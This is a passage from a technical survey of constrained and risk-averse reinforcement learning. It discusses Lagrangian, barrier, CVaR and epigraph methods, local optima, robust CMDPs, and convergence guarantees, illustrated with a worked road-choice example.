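| 6 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

With the proportional term, p peaks at 0.68 and then settles at 0.4, the optimal policy. Every policy has almost the same score at the final Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier alone is not enough to reach the optimal policy. The damping from the proportional term is also needed.

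Stooke and colleagues derive the damping for a continuous-time problem with an equality constraint. For deep reinforcement learning, they claim better behaviour in experiments but offer no guarantee. The method can start from any policy. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause a destructively large step.

Stooke and colleagues also correct for the scale of rewards. If the road rewards are in dimes instead of dollars, the right multiplier is 8 instead of 0.8, and all the controller settings have to be ten times larger. To avoid this, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. On the road this ratio is 0.8 in dollars and 8 in dimes, so the right multiplier is 1 whatever the unit. In a simulated navigation task, training was almost identical whether they scaled the rewards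 by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Quadratic penalties and log barriers

Another option is to add a fixed function of the cost to the objective instead of learning a multiplier. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes a penalty on the square of any violation. It finds that a small penalty weight leaves serious violations, while a large one tends to cause rapid oscillation.

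Both problems occur on the road. With a limit of 2 on mean damage and a penalty weight K, the agent maximises

6 + 4p − (K/2) max(0, 5p − 2)².

At the maximum, the damage exceeds the limit by 0.8/K, so no finite weight K enforces the limit exactly. The damage is 2.8 with K = 1 and 2.08 with K = 10. A larger weight reduces the excess but requires smaller policy steps. With a step size of 0.05, any K above 1.6 makes the agent jump back and forth across the optimum instead of settling there.

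A log barrier keeps the policy on the safe side. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses an objective of the form

J(θ) + η log(d − C(θ)),

where η is now the strength of the barrier. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the gradient pushes the policy away. On the road, the maximum is at p = 0.4 − 0.25η. With η = 0.1, the agent takes the short road with probability 0.375 and has a mean damage of 1.875. It gives up 0.1 in mean reward in exchange for a margin below the limit.

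This method needs a starting policy strictly within the limit, since the logarithm is otherwise undefined. The paper claims that exploration is then safe, meaning that each training policy keeps its expected cost within the limit, although single runs can still exceed it. It also claims that the policies approach a stationary point, and that such points are approximately optimal for the CMDP.

The method has no multiplier to tune, but its step size must be chosen carefully. With a step size of 0.05 and η = 0.1, the road agent would jump from p = 0.3 to p = 0.45, which is over the limit. The paper describes tuning the step size as the main challenge. Stooke and colleagues add that a robot's randomly initialised policy may not satisfy the limit, and that noisy cost estimates can make it hard to tell whether a policy does.

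### Comparisons on simulated robots

Many comparisons of these methods use Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks released in 2019 by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei. A robot moves towards a series of goals and incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. The robots range from a point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the original Safety Gym tests. This conflicts with the earlier finding in favour of CPO, but the tasks were different, and Lagrangian methods are very sensitive to the multiplier's step size.

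Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used the ordinary multiplier update. They measured the total violation over training, averaging four runs for each setting. Adding the proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of multiplier step sizes and kept returns high. A very fast integral update also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the return. The derivative term prevented overshoot in the task they show.

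However, an independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes the state-augmentation method mentioned earlier, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. The table gives the paper's results for a simulated car during training. The methods marked "Lagrangian" learn a multiplier, and the spread is one standard deviation.

| Method | Task score | Mean safety cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
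|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 ± 0.46 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 2.91 ± 0.46 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian, mean limit | 2.91 ± 0.47 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.61 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian, CVaR limit | 2.72 ± 0.64 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 ± 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit the mean, but the highest 99% quantile in the table. The CVaR limit reduced both the mean and the tail, with a slightly lower task score. Sauté RL reduced both further, though its mean of 0.22 and 99% quantile of 0 imply that the few episodes with any cost averaged at least 22. The winning method's developers made this comparison, and the methods it compares have different kinds of limit, so the table reflects the choice of constraint as much as the quality of the algorithms.

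Achiam and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of starting values when they ran the primal-dual baseline on the point mass with initial multipliers of 0 and 1,000. The high value kept the robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. The road example suggests why. At p = 0 and κ = 0.1, the multiplier falls by only 0.2 per round, so from 1,000 the agent would take the long road for about 5,000 rounds before it tried anything else. A high initial multiplier doesn't prevent later violations, because it may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a dangerous behaviour with a high return.

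Tessler and colleagues also used two initial multipliers, 0 for the robots and 0.6 for a simulated Mars rover, but the tasks differed, so their results do not isolate the effect of the initial multiplier. The main experiments in these papers do not isolate the effect of the starting policy either. A new random seed changes the data the agent collects and usually the network's initial weights too, so differences across seeds can come from either.

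## Why training stops at local optima and why the starting policy matters

A policy gradient method changes the policy in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy is better. Which local optimum it reaches depends on the starting policy. For limits on CVaR and on probabilities, Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to locally optimal policies. Several features of a problem can create such local optima, but a limit on expected cost does not create them by itself.

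### Expected costs alone create no traps

A small change can improve any feasible policy that is not already optimal if the agent can set its action probabilities separately in each state, every policy visits every state, and the problem depends only on expected reward and expected cost.

The proof uses occupancy measures. Let ν belong to the current policy and ν* to a better feasible one. For any t between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − t)ν + tν* is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because reward and cost are linear in ν, that policy earns more than the current one and stays within the limit. Its action probabilities are

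πₜ(a | s) = [(1 − t) ν(s, a) + t ν*(s, a)] / [(1 − t) ν(s) + t ν*(s)],

which are close to the current ones when t is small.

Training can stop at a local optimum when the current policy never visits some states. Suppose an agent can turn left at a junction for a reward of 6, or turn right towards a second junction, where it chooses between 0 and 10. If it turns right with probability x and then takes the 10 with probability y, its mean reward is 6(1 − x) + 10xy. At x = y = 0 it earns 6. A small increase in x lowers the reward, and a change in y has no effect because the agent never reaches the second junction. Following the best policy with a small probability t, and the current policy otherwise, would raise the reward. But this mixed policy takes the 10 every time it reaches the second junction, so y would have to jump from 0 to 1, however small t was.

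The trap disappears if one run in ten starts at the second junction. A higher y then always pays, and once y exceeds 0.6, turning right pays too. For this reason, theorems about policy gradients usually assume that runs start in every state with some positive probability μ(s). Under this assumption, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, recall, every policy π in an ordinary MDP satisfies

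J(π*) − J(π) ≤ G(π) / [(1 − γ) min μ(s)],

where π* is the best policy and G(π) is the largest improvement that the gradient at π predicts for a move to any other policy. If G is zero, π is optimal. But the factor in front of G can be huge. With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99 it is 10,000, so a nearly flat gradient doesn't show that the policy is nearly optimal.

Kitamura and colleagues extend the inequality to the convex problems that Zahavy and colleagues study, which include CMDPs. Their proof works only if the function is finite, so a hard limit has to be replaced by a penalty on the amount over the limit. In the road example with a damage limit of 2, a penalty of 1 per unit of excess damage gives the score 6 + 4p − max(0, 5p − 2). This score rises to 7.6 at p = 0.4 and then falls, so every starting policy leads to the right one. Any penalty above 0.8 per unit has the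 same effect.

### Nonlinear risk

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure payment of 6 and a sure payment of 10, and takes the 10 with probability p. The variance of the payment may be at most 3. As with the road rewards, the variance is 16p(1 − p), so p must be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Always taking the 10 is allowed, but a method that keeps every training policy within the limit can't move from the lower range to the upper one in small steps. If it starts at p = 0, it stops at about p = 0.25, with a mean of 7.

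A primal-dual method can cross the gap because it allows violations during training. With the settings from the first primal-dual run on the road, the agent moves from p = 0 to p = 1 in five rounds and exceeds the limit twice, at about p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. In this example, requiring safety throughout training lowers the final reward by 3 units.

Putting risk in the objective can also create a local optimum. If the road agent maximises its mean reward minus 0.06 times the CVaR of damage, its score is 6 − 2p up to p = 0.5 and 3 + 4p above that. The score falls from 6 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then rises to 7 at p = 1, so an agent that starts below 0.5 ends on the long road and one that starts above 0.5 ends on the short road.

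A higher weight on CVaR doesn't help an agent that starts with p above 0.5. CVaR is constant there, so the score rises by 4 per unit of p whatever the weight. With a weight of 1, the long road scores 6 and the short road −40, yet training still moves an agent that starts at p = 0.6 to the short road. An untrained neural network often gives two actions roughly equal probabilities, which in this problem puts it near the dividing point, where small random differences decide which road it learns to take.

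Local search can also help. Chow and colleagues look for a local saddle point, a combination of policy, reserve and multiplier at which no small change in the policy or the reserve raises the Lagrangian and no change in the multiplier lowers it. With a CVaR limit of 20 on the road, one such point is p = 0.2 with a reserve of 0 and a multiplier of 0.04, where the Lagrangian is 6.8. The short road with a reserve of 50 would score 8.8 at the same multiplier, which is why no multiplier makes p = 0.2 the best policy overall. An agent that only compares nearby policies and reserves never finds that alternative, so it can settle on p = 0.2, the best policy within the limit.

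### Policies that cannot tell states apart

An agent with a limited view can get stuck even if only the mean reward matters. Suppose it passes two forks that look identical, and it can't remember what it did at the first. It earns 10 if it takes the short road both times, 6 if it takes the long road both times, and nothing if its choices differ. It has to use the same probability p at both forks, so its mean reward is

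10p² + 6(1 − p)².

The slope is 32p − 12, which is negative below p = 0.375 and positive above it. Training that starts below 0.375 therefore leads to p = 0 and a reward of 6, while training that starts above it leads to p = 1 and a reward of 10.

The underlying MDP has three states: the first fork, the second fork after a short road, and the second fork after a long one. If the agent could choose separately in each state, and some runs started in each, the argument from occupancy measures would apply and training would not get stuck. But the agent uses a single p for all three states, so usually no policy it can follow has an occupancy measure equal to the mixture of two others.

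Restricting the policies can also split the feasible set into separate parts. Suppose mismatched choices cause 10 units of damage and the mean damage may be at most 2. The constraint is then 20p(1 − p) ≤ 2, which holds only when p is at most about 0.11 or at least about 0.89. The variance limit produces a similar gap, but here the constraint is on a mean.

One remedy is to give the agent a little memory. If it tosses a coin before the run and remembers the result at both forks, it can take the short road twice with probability w and the long road twice otherwise. Its mean reward is then 6 + 4w, which rises steadily with w, so there is no worse local optimum where training can stop. Another remedy is to train from several starts. If the starting p is uniformly random, five independent attempts all end at the worse policy with probability 0.375⁵, or 0.7%. This calculation is optimistic for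 neural networks because their random initial weights often produce similar starting policies.

Neural networks are less restricted. They usually receive enough information to distinguish states, but they use the same weights for all of them, so a change that makes an action more likely in one state also affects other states. A large network may come close to choosing separately in each state, but the proof that assumes separate choices doesn't cover it.

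### Blindness to success

An agent that optimises CVaR learns only from its worst runs, so it may never learn from its best ones. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". Their agent maximises the average of the lowest share τ of returns, for example the lowest 5%. The standard method, by Aviv Tamar and others, samples N runs, finds the return q that marks the top of the lowest share τ, and estimates the gradient as

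1/(τN) × the sum of (Rᵢ − q) uᵢ over all runs with Rᵢ ≤ q,

where Rᵢ is the return of run i and uᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. Runs above q are left out, and runs exactly at q have a weight of zero. If all the worst runs have the same return, the whole estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the lowest fraction β of its returns are all equal. If β exceeds τ, the gradient vanishes. In the road example, suppose again that half a unit of reward offsets one unit of damage. A trip then returns 6 on the long road, 10 on the short road without an accident, and −15 with one. When p is above 0.5, accidents happen on more than 5% of trips, so the worst 5% all return −15 and the gradient is zero. Training then doesn't lead the agent to take the long road more often, although taking it every time would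 raise its CVaR from −15 to 6.

Sampling error offers a way out, because a batch may happen to contain unusually few of the worst outcomes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at any time in the next n training steps is at most

n exp(−2N(β − τ)²).

The proof bounds the chance that the agent escapes the local optimum at a single step. If the agent doesn't escape, its policy stays the same, so the same bound applies at the next step. With a million steps, 400 runs per batch, τ = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escape is below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches make escape less likely because they reduce sampling error.

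The bound is weak for narrow barriers unless the batches are large. If the road agent always takes the short road, β is only 0.1. With 400 runs per batch, the bound exceeds 1 after eight steps, so it rules nothing out. With 4,000 runs per batch, it is about 0.2% for a million steps.

#### The guarded maze

In the main experiment, an agent walks through a maze to a goal worth 16 points and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The short path has the highest mean return, but a longer path around the zone has the highest mean return over the worst 5% of episodes.

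Tamar's method failed to learn the long path. At times during training, the agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most training steps, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the goal, so they all returned −32 and the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues propose two changes, combined in an algorithm called CeSoR. The first, soft risk, starts with the agent learning from all runs, as in ordinary risk-neutral training, and linearly reduces that share to τ over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a high probability of a guard, and generates more training episodes with those conditions. CeSoR learned the long path. With the sampler alone, the agent remained blind to its successes. With soft risk alone, it saw successful long-path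 episodes but learned the short path.

The road example shows why soft risk alone can fail, and why starting from an ordinarily trained policy doesn't help. Ordinary training leads to the short road, whose mean return is 7.5, against 6 for the long road. As long as the agent learns from more than the worst 10% of trips, the trips it ignores all return 10. Replacing a few short trips with long ones therefore still looks like a loss of the same size as in ordinary training, so the agent stays at a local optimum. Once the share falls below 10%, the remaining trips all return −15, so the gradient is zero and the agent is on a plateau.

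It is less clear why the sampler prevents this. CeSoR samples risky episodes more often and gives them lower weights to correct for the oversampling. On average, exact weights would also cancel any added caution in the early phase. In the experiments, Greenberg and colleagues restricted the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which gave very risky episodes more influence than exact weights would have. This may partly explain the effect.

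In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic driver, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost at the 1% level by 28% compared with the baselines. Tamar's method did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR. In another task, which assigns servers to user requests, Tamar's method learned a cautious but wasteful policy that ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more at peak load.

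#### Remedies since 2022

CeSoR's sampler needs control over the training environment. That is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid this requirement. Their policy combines a risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s).

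The agent also learns the weight w(s). Because of the risk-neutral part, some runs reach the goal from the beginning of training, so the worst returns are no longer all the same. In a small maze with a cell of highly variable reward, the trained agent relied on π′ mainly near the start, where it had to choose the longer path, because the risk-neutral actions were also the cautious ones for the rest of the way.

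The method depends on that overlap. The road example has only one state, and the risk-neutral action is wrong there, so mixing it in would push the agent further towards accidents. Luo and colleagues also found that training a risk-neutral neural network in advance often led to a suboptimal cautious policy, so they train πⁿ alongside the rest of the policy, using stored runs.

Luo and Delage describe two further methods that let every run contribute. Kim and Min's method (2024) predicts the probability that a run will end among the worst and weights its rewards accordingly. Return capping, from Mead and colleagues (2025), maximises the mean of min(R, q*), where q* is the VaR of the best policy's return. In the road example, q* is 6. Capping reduces an accident-free short trip from 10 to 6, so the mean for the short road falls to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 15 = 3.9, compared with 6 for the long road.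 The agent then moves towards the long road from every starting policy. But q* isn't known in advance. If the agent used its current VaR of −15 as the cap, every trip would count as −15 and the gradient would vanish again.

The VaR term that Luo and Delage add in their 2026 method averages the VaRs over the worst share τ. This average equals CVaR, so adding it doesn't change the best policy. In the simplest version of their update, the advantage of an action at level β is β minus the probability that its outcome falls below the current estimate of the VaR at that level. If the road agent's estimate at the 5% level is −14, the long road's advantage is 0.05 and the short road's is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. A good outcome therefore counts in an action's favour even if it is far above the tail. Luo and Delage report that the method consistently outperformed existing ones in tasks where cautious behaviour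 is easy to recognise.

### Starts outside the limit

If training starts with a policy that violates the limit, most methods first adjust it in whatever direction lowers the cost. This can end at a local minimum that still violates the limit, so Tessler and colleagues had to assume that every local minimum of the cost that guides training is feasible.

For an expected discounted cost, the assumption holds under the conditions at the start of this section if a feasible policy exists and the guiding cost is the constrained cost. Minimising that cost is then an ordinary MDP problem, and every local minimum is global.

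The assumption can fail for CVaR. Suppose the road agent must keep the CVaR of damage at or below 20, and training starts at p = 0.6. Every policy above p = 0.5 has a CVaR of 50, so small changes in p don't change the CVaR. Once the reserve in Chow and colleagues' algorithm has settled at the VaR of 50, no trip's damage exceeds it, so the cost term disappears from the policy update. The updates then only increase reward, which raises p to 1. The multiplier keeps rising, but it multiplies a gradient of zero, so raising its upper limit, as their algorithm does in such cases, would not help.

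The long road is strictly within the limit, as Chow and colleagues' proof requires, but training may still fail to find it. In this example, limiting the accident probability to 2% instead would solve the problem. That limit permits exactly the same policies as the original one, those with p up to 0.2, and the accident probability falls steadily as p decreases, whatever the starting policy.

An expected cost can also have an infeasible local minimum if the policy is restricted. Suppose taking the short road at both of the identical forks causes 3 units of damage, taking it at only one causes 10, and taking the long road at both causes none. If the agent takes the short road with probability p at each fork, the mean damage is 3p² + 20p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.59. An agent that starts above 0.59 reduces its mean damage by moving to p = 1 and gets stuck there with a mean damage of 3, which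 is infeasible if the limit is 2.

Staying outside the limit for a long time also causes numerical problems. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) studies robots that must reach and stay in a target region without ever entering an unsafe state. A common Lagrangian for this problem penalises only positive violations, with a limit of zero, so the multiplier can never fall, and it grows for as long as the robot is unsafe. The policy gradient grows in proportion, which makes training unstable. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, keeps the steps small but also shrinks the reward gradient, to 1% of its original size at λ = 99.

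So and Fan use the epigraph form instead, which replaces the multiplier with a target for the objective. For the road with a mean-damage limit of 2, one picks a target reward y and minimises the larger of two shortfalls,

max{ y − (6 + 4p), 5p − 2 }.

If the minimum is zero or less, some feasible policy reaches the target. A target of y = 8 is too high because the minimum is 0.22. At y = 7 the minimum is −0.33, so a higher target is possible. Repeatedly halving the interval gives y = 7.6, where the minimum is zero and only p = 0.4 attains it, whereas all policies tie at the best Lagrange multiplier.

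The target is in the same units as the reward, and changing it does not change the size of the gradients. So and Fan report that, in simulations that included an F-16 fighter jet flying near the ground, their controllers were at least as safe as existing ones and could stabilise the system from many more starting states. But the epigraph form doesn't remove local minima. With a CVaR limit of 20 on the road, an agent at p = 0.6 would still have a shortfall of 30 that no small change reduces.

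### Uncertain dynamics and conflicting gradients

Sometimes a designer knows only that the true transition probabilities belong to some set of models. In a robust MDP, the agent optimises its worst-case result over this set. In a robust constrained MDP, it must also meet each limit under the worst model for that limit. Optimising for worst cases can create suboptimal local optima, even if the agent can choose separately in every state and the objective and limits depend only on expected values.

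Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs such a trap with only two models. His construction also works with the rewards from the two forks, which are 10 for two short roads, 6 for two long ones and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses a short or long road, arrives in town A or B, and chooses again. In one model, the first short road leads to A and the first long road to B, and in the other model they are reversed. The agent doesn't know which model is right.

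The agent earns 6 under both maps if it always takes the long road and 10 if it always takes the short road. But no small change improves the policy of always taking the long road. Taking the short road more often in A causes mismatches under the second map and does no harm under the first, where the agent never reaches A. The same is true of B with the maps reversed. Taking the short road more often at the start causes mismatches under both maps. If only one map were possible, the agent could learn the right choice in the unvisited town and then change its choice at the start. Uncertainty about the map has much the same effect here as being unable to tell the two towns apart.

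#### The epigraph cure and its withdrawal

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that a further conflict can arise when an agent minimises one cost subject to a limit on another. The Lagrangian adds the worst case of the first cost to λ times the worst case of the second, and these worst cases may occur under different models. In their example, the agent starts with a policy that always takes action a₂. Taking a₁ slightly more often reduces the first cost under one model and raises the second under the other. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although a policy that always takes a₁ has a lower Lagrangian value.

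They prove that a slightly modified version of this example has a strict local minimum that is worse than the best policy by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.7, and a run's total for either cost lies between 0 and 10. The local minimum can exist even at the best possible multiplier, so a better way of finding the multiplier wouldn't remove it.

They proposed using the epigraph form to solve this. An outer loop searches for the lowest achievable target for the first cost. An inner loop reduces the largest shortfall, using only the gradient of the cost and model that are worst at each step. They argued that the gradients could not cancel because the algorithm never adds gradients from different models. They also claimed that the inner problem had no suboptimal local minima and that theirs was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy in a robust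 constrained MDP.

An erratum withdraws both claims. The proof assumed that the smallest improvement available from any one of several gradients equals the smallest improvement available from any average of them. The erratum gives a one-dimensional counterexample with gradients of −1 and 1. Each gradient alone gives an improvement of 1, but their average is 0 and gives none. Averages matter when two models are equally bad, as in the example with the maps, because a step that helps under one model makes the other the worse one, and the next step undoes the first.

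The erratum cites the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, which shows that the claims themselves are false. Its counterexample has three states, two actions, two models and no constraints. A policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. If gradient descent starts at the worse policy with a small enough step size, no action probability ever moves by more than three times the step size. The 2026 paper also refutes a similar 2023 result by Wang and others, in whose proof the 2024 paper had claimed to correct a serious error.

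It also proves that, in a robust constrained MDP, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. This remains true if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. Without constraints, dynamic programming solves rectangular problems efficiently. In the problems the proof constructs, the worst-case costs and their gradients are easy to compute, so the hard part is finding a feasible policy. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve all such problems, whatever its starting policy.

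#### When the traps disappear

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions under which local minima are global, if runs can start in every state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case model of the transition probabilities. The second is that one of a policy's worst-case models gives the highest expected cost among them for every state and action, so a change to the policy that helps under that model helps under all of them. Rectangular problems without limits meet the second condition.

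The first condition is less useful than it looks. Li proves that if the set of models is finite and every policy has a unique worst model, then all policies have the same worst model, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with that model. This is because, as one policy gradually changes into another, the worst model can change only at a policy where two models tie for worst, and the condition rules out ties.

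Ordinary CMDPs meet the first condition because they have only one set of transition probabilities. The epigraph method's inner problem therefore has no suboptimal local minima in this case, even though the general claim was wrong. The theorem about conflicting gradients in the Lagrangian also still holds.

The erratum also leaves the experiments in the 2024 paper unchanged. They used randomly generated problems with five limits, in three versions: five possible models, a rectangular set of models and a single known model. Averaged over ten random seeds, the epigraph method quickly found a feasible policy with a low cost in all three versions. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the rectangular set, and averaging its policies failed with the five models. NP-hardness concerns the worst problems in a class, so it is compatible with good results on random ones.

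## What is proved, and about which policy

Convergence theorems for constrained reinforcement learning can sound alike but cover different things. Some cover only the best achievable value, and others cover the average of all the policies in a training run. A smaller group covers the final policy, which is the one an operator normally deploys. Almost all the global results are for limits on expected cost.

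### Zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The result covers continuous as well as finite sets of states and actions. The proof uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures.

The theorem assumes that the agent may use any policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every policy the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. Let J* be the best value over all feasible policies, and D the value that the best price predicts when the agent has only the network's policies. The paper states that

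J* ≥ D ≥ J* − (B₀ + ΛB) ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the costs of a single step, and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers for slightly stricter limits.

The error term is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The paper shows that the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), but converting an occupancy measure into a total reward requires dividing by 1 − γ again. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its state for one where it earns nothing, and no limit binds, so Λ is zero. With γ = 0.99, the best policy never leaves and has a value of 100. If every policy in the restricted class leaves with a probability of at least 0.0005 per step, then ε is 0.001 and the best value in the class is 95.3. The stated bound allows a loss of only 0.1, while the corrected one allows 10. A rich enough class still brings the gap close to zero, but the class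 has to be much richer when γ is near 1. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks are often not rich enough, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action distribution.

They also analyse dual descent, which finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, adjusts the multiplier according to that policy's costs, and repeats. Their convergence theorem assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the highest possible Lagrangian at every multiplier, which rules out bad local optima. Under this assumption, the dual value, which is the highest Lagrangian at the final multiplier, is close to J*. Because of the tie in the road example, the solver can return the policy of always taking the short road even when the dual value is exactly right. The abstract's claim of convergence "to the optimal solution" is therefore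 stronger than what the theorem proves.

In the paper's experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when each value got only a single policy gradient step. It stayed larger when the grid's cells were grouped into coarse blocks, with one rule for each block.

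### Gradient domination

Gradient domination partly justifies the assumption that a learning algorithm can get close to the highest Lagrangian. The inequality in the previous section had a factor of 1/[(1 − γ) min μ(s)], which can be huge. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), by Alekh Agarwal and others, derives such bounds from a more informative quantity. If the agent can set each action probability separately, then

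J(π*) − J(π) ≤ max over s of [ν*(s)/ν(s)] × G(π),

where ν*(s) and ν(s) are the shares of time that the best policy and the current policy spend in state s, and G(π) is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts. If the best policy spends 30% of its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.1%, the factor is at least 300. A small gradient then means little.

Training runs don't have to start in the same states as runs in actual use. A designer can start them in states that the current policy rarely reaches, which raises ν(s) there and lowers the factor. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian of a CMDP is the objective of an ordinary MDP, so the inequality applies to it. But the constraint limits the mean cost under the true initial distribution, so the multiplier updates must use runs that start from that distribution, even if the policy updates use others.

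Nonlinear risk measures weaken the result. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) studies objectives that apply a coherent risk measure at every step, like the nested CVaR described earlier. Its version of the inequality has extra error terms because the risk measure's weights on bad outcomes change with the policy. A gradient of zero therefore no longer guarantees an optimal policy.

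### A rate for the average policy

In 2020, Dongsheng Ding and others published a primal-dual method with a global convergence rate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give an extended analysis. The method replaces the ordinary policy gradient with the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. If the policy has one adjustable number for each action in each state, the update is

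new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(η A(s, a)/(1 − γ)),

where A is the advantage under the reward r − λc. How often the agent visits s does not appear in this formula, so rarely visited states change as quickly as common ones. This avoids the problem of the large factor in gradient domination. In exchange, the main theorem assumes that the agent knows the exact advantages in every state, even those it hardly ever visits.

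Suppose that rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and that some policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ. After T rounds, the average shortfall in reward is at most

7/[(1 − γ)² √T],

and the average cost exceeds the limit by at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/[(1 − γ)² √T]. Neither bound depends on the number of states, and a similar result holds from any starting policy. The constants are large, however. With γ = 0.9 the total reward is at most 10, and guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 1 takes 490,000 rounds. With γ = 0.99 the total is at most 100, and the same guarantee takes 4.9 billion rounds.

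For the ordinary policy gradient, the paper's bound shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4) and grows with the number of states and actions. It also requires a starting policy whose reward is at least that of the best feasible policy. Such a policy is either already optimal or over the limit, so the theorem does not cover training that starts from a cautious policy. Ding and colleagues leave a less restrictive result to future work.

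Both theorems concern averages over all rounds, which can hide what happens in individual rounds. For example, with a damage limit of 2, the road agent's price cycle described earlier runs as follows.

| Price | Best road | Mean damage | Damage minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | short | 5 | +3 |
| 0.95 | long | 0 | −2 |
| 0.75 | short | 5 | +3 |
| 1.05 | long | 0 | −2 |
| 0.85 | long | 0 | −2 |

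The Lagrange multiplier then returns to 0.65. The average damage of 2 and average reward of 7.6 match those of the optimal policy, but an operator who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one that either always or never takes the short road.

The bound on violations allows rounds below the limit to offset rounds above it. Researchers call this running total weak regret, whereas strong regret adds up only the excesses. After 1,000 rounds of the cycle, weak regret is 0 and strong regret is 1,200. An algorithm whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds cannot cycle like this forever. But *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (preprint, September 2026) notes that such a bound applies to a random mixture of the policies, not directly to the final one. The share of bad rounds must shrink to zero, but the last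 round may still be bad.

An operator can deploy the average by picking a round at random and using the policy from that round. If the road agent picks a new round before every trip, it behaves exactly like p = 0.4. If the manufacturer picks one round for each vehicle and installs that policy permanently, 40% of vehicles always take the short road. In an October preprint, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that random selection meets the limit only in expectation over the draw, and that the operator has to store every policy from training.

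One can combine the stored policies into a single one by averaging their occupancy measures, but not by averaging their action probabilities. In the example from the previous section, turning left at the first junction earns 6, and turning right leads to a second junction with a choice between 0 and 10. Suppose one policy turns right and takes the 10, while the other turns left but would take the 0 if it reached the second junction. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss earns 8 on average. Averaging their action probabilities at each junction instead earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5. Averaging occupancy measures gives the correct policy because only the first policy visits the second junction, but these measures are hard to compute for large problems.

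Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the oscillation instead. They include the multiplier in the agent's state and keep updating it after deployment. In the road example, the agent would keep taking the short road on two trips out of five, and the limit would hold on average over time.

### Guarantees for the final policy

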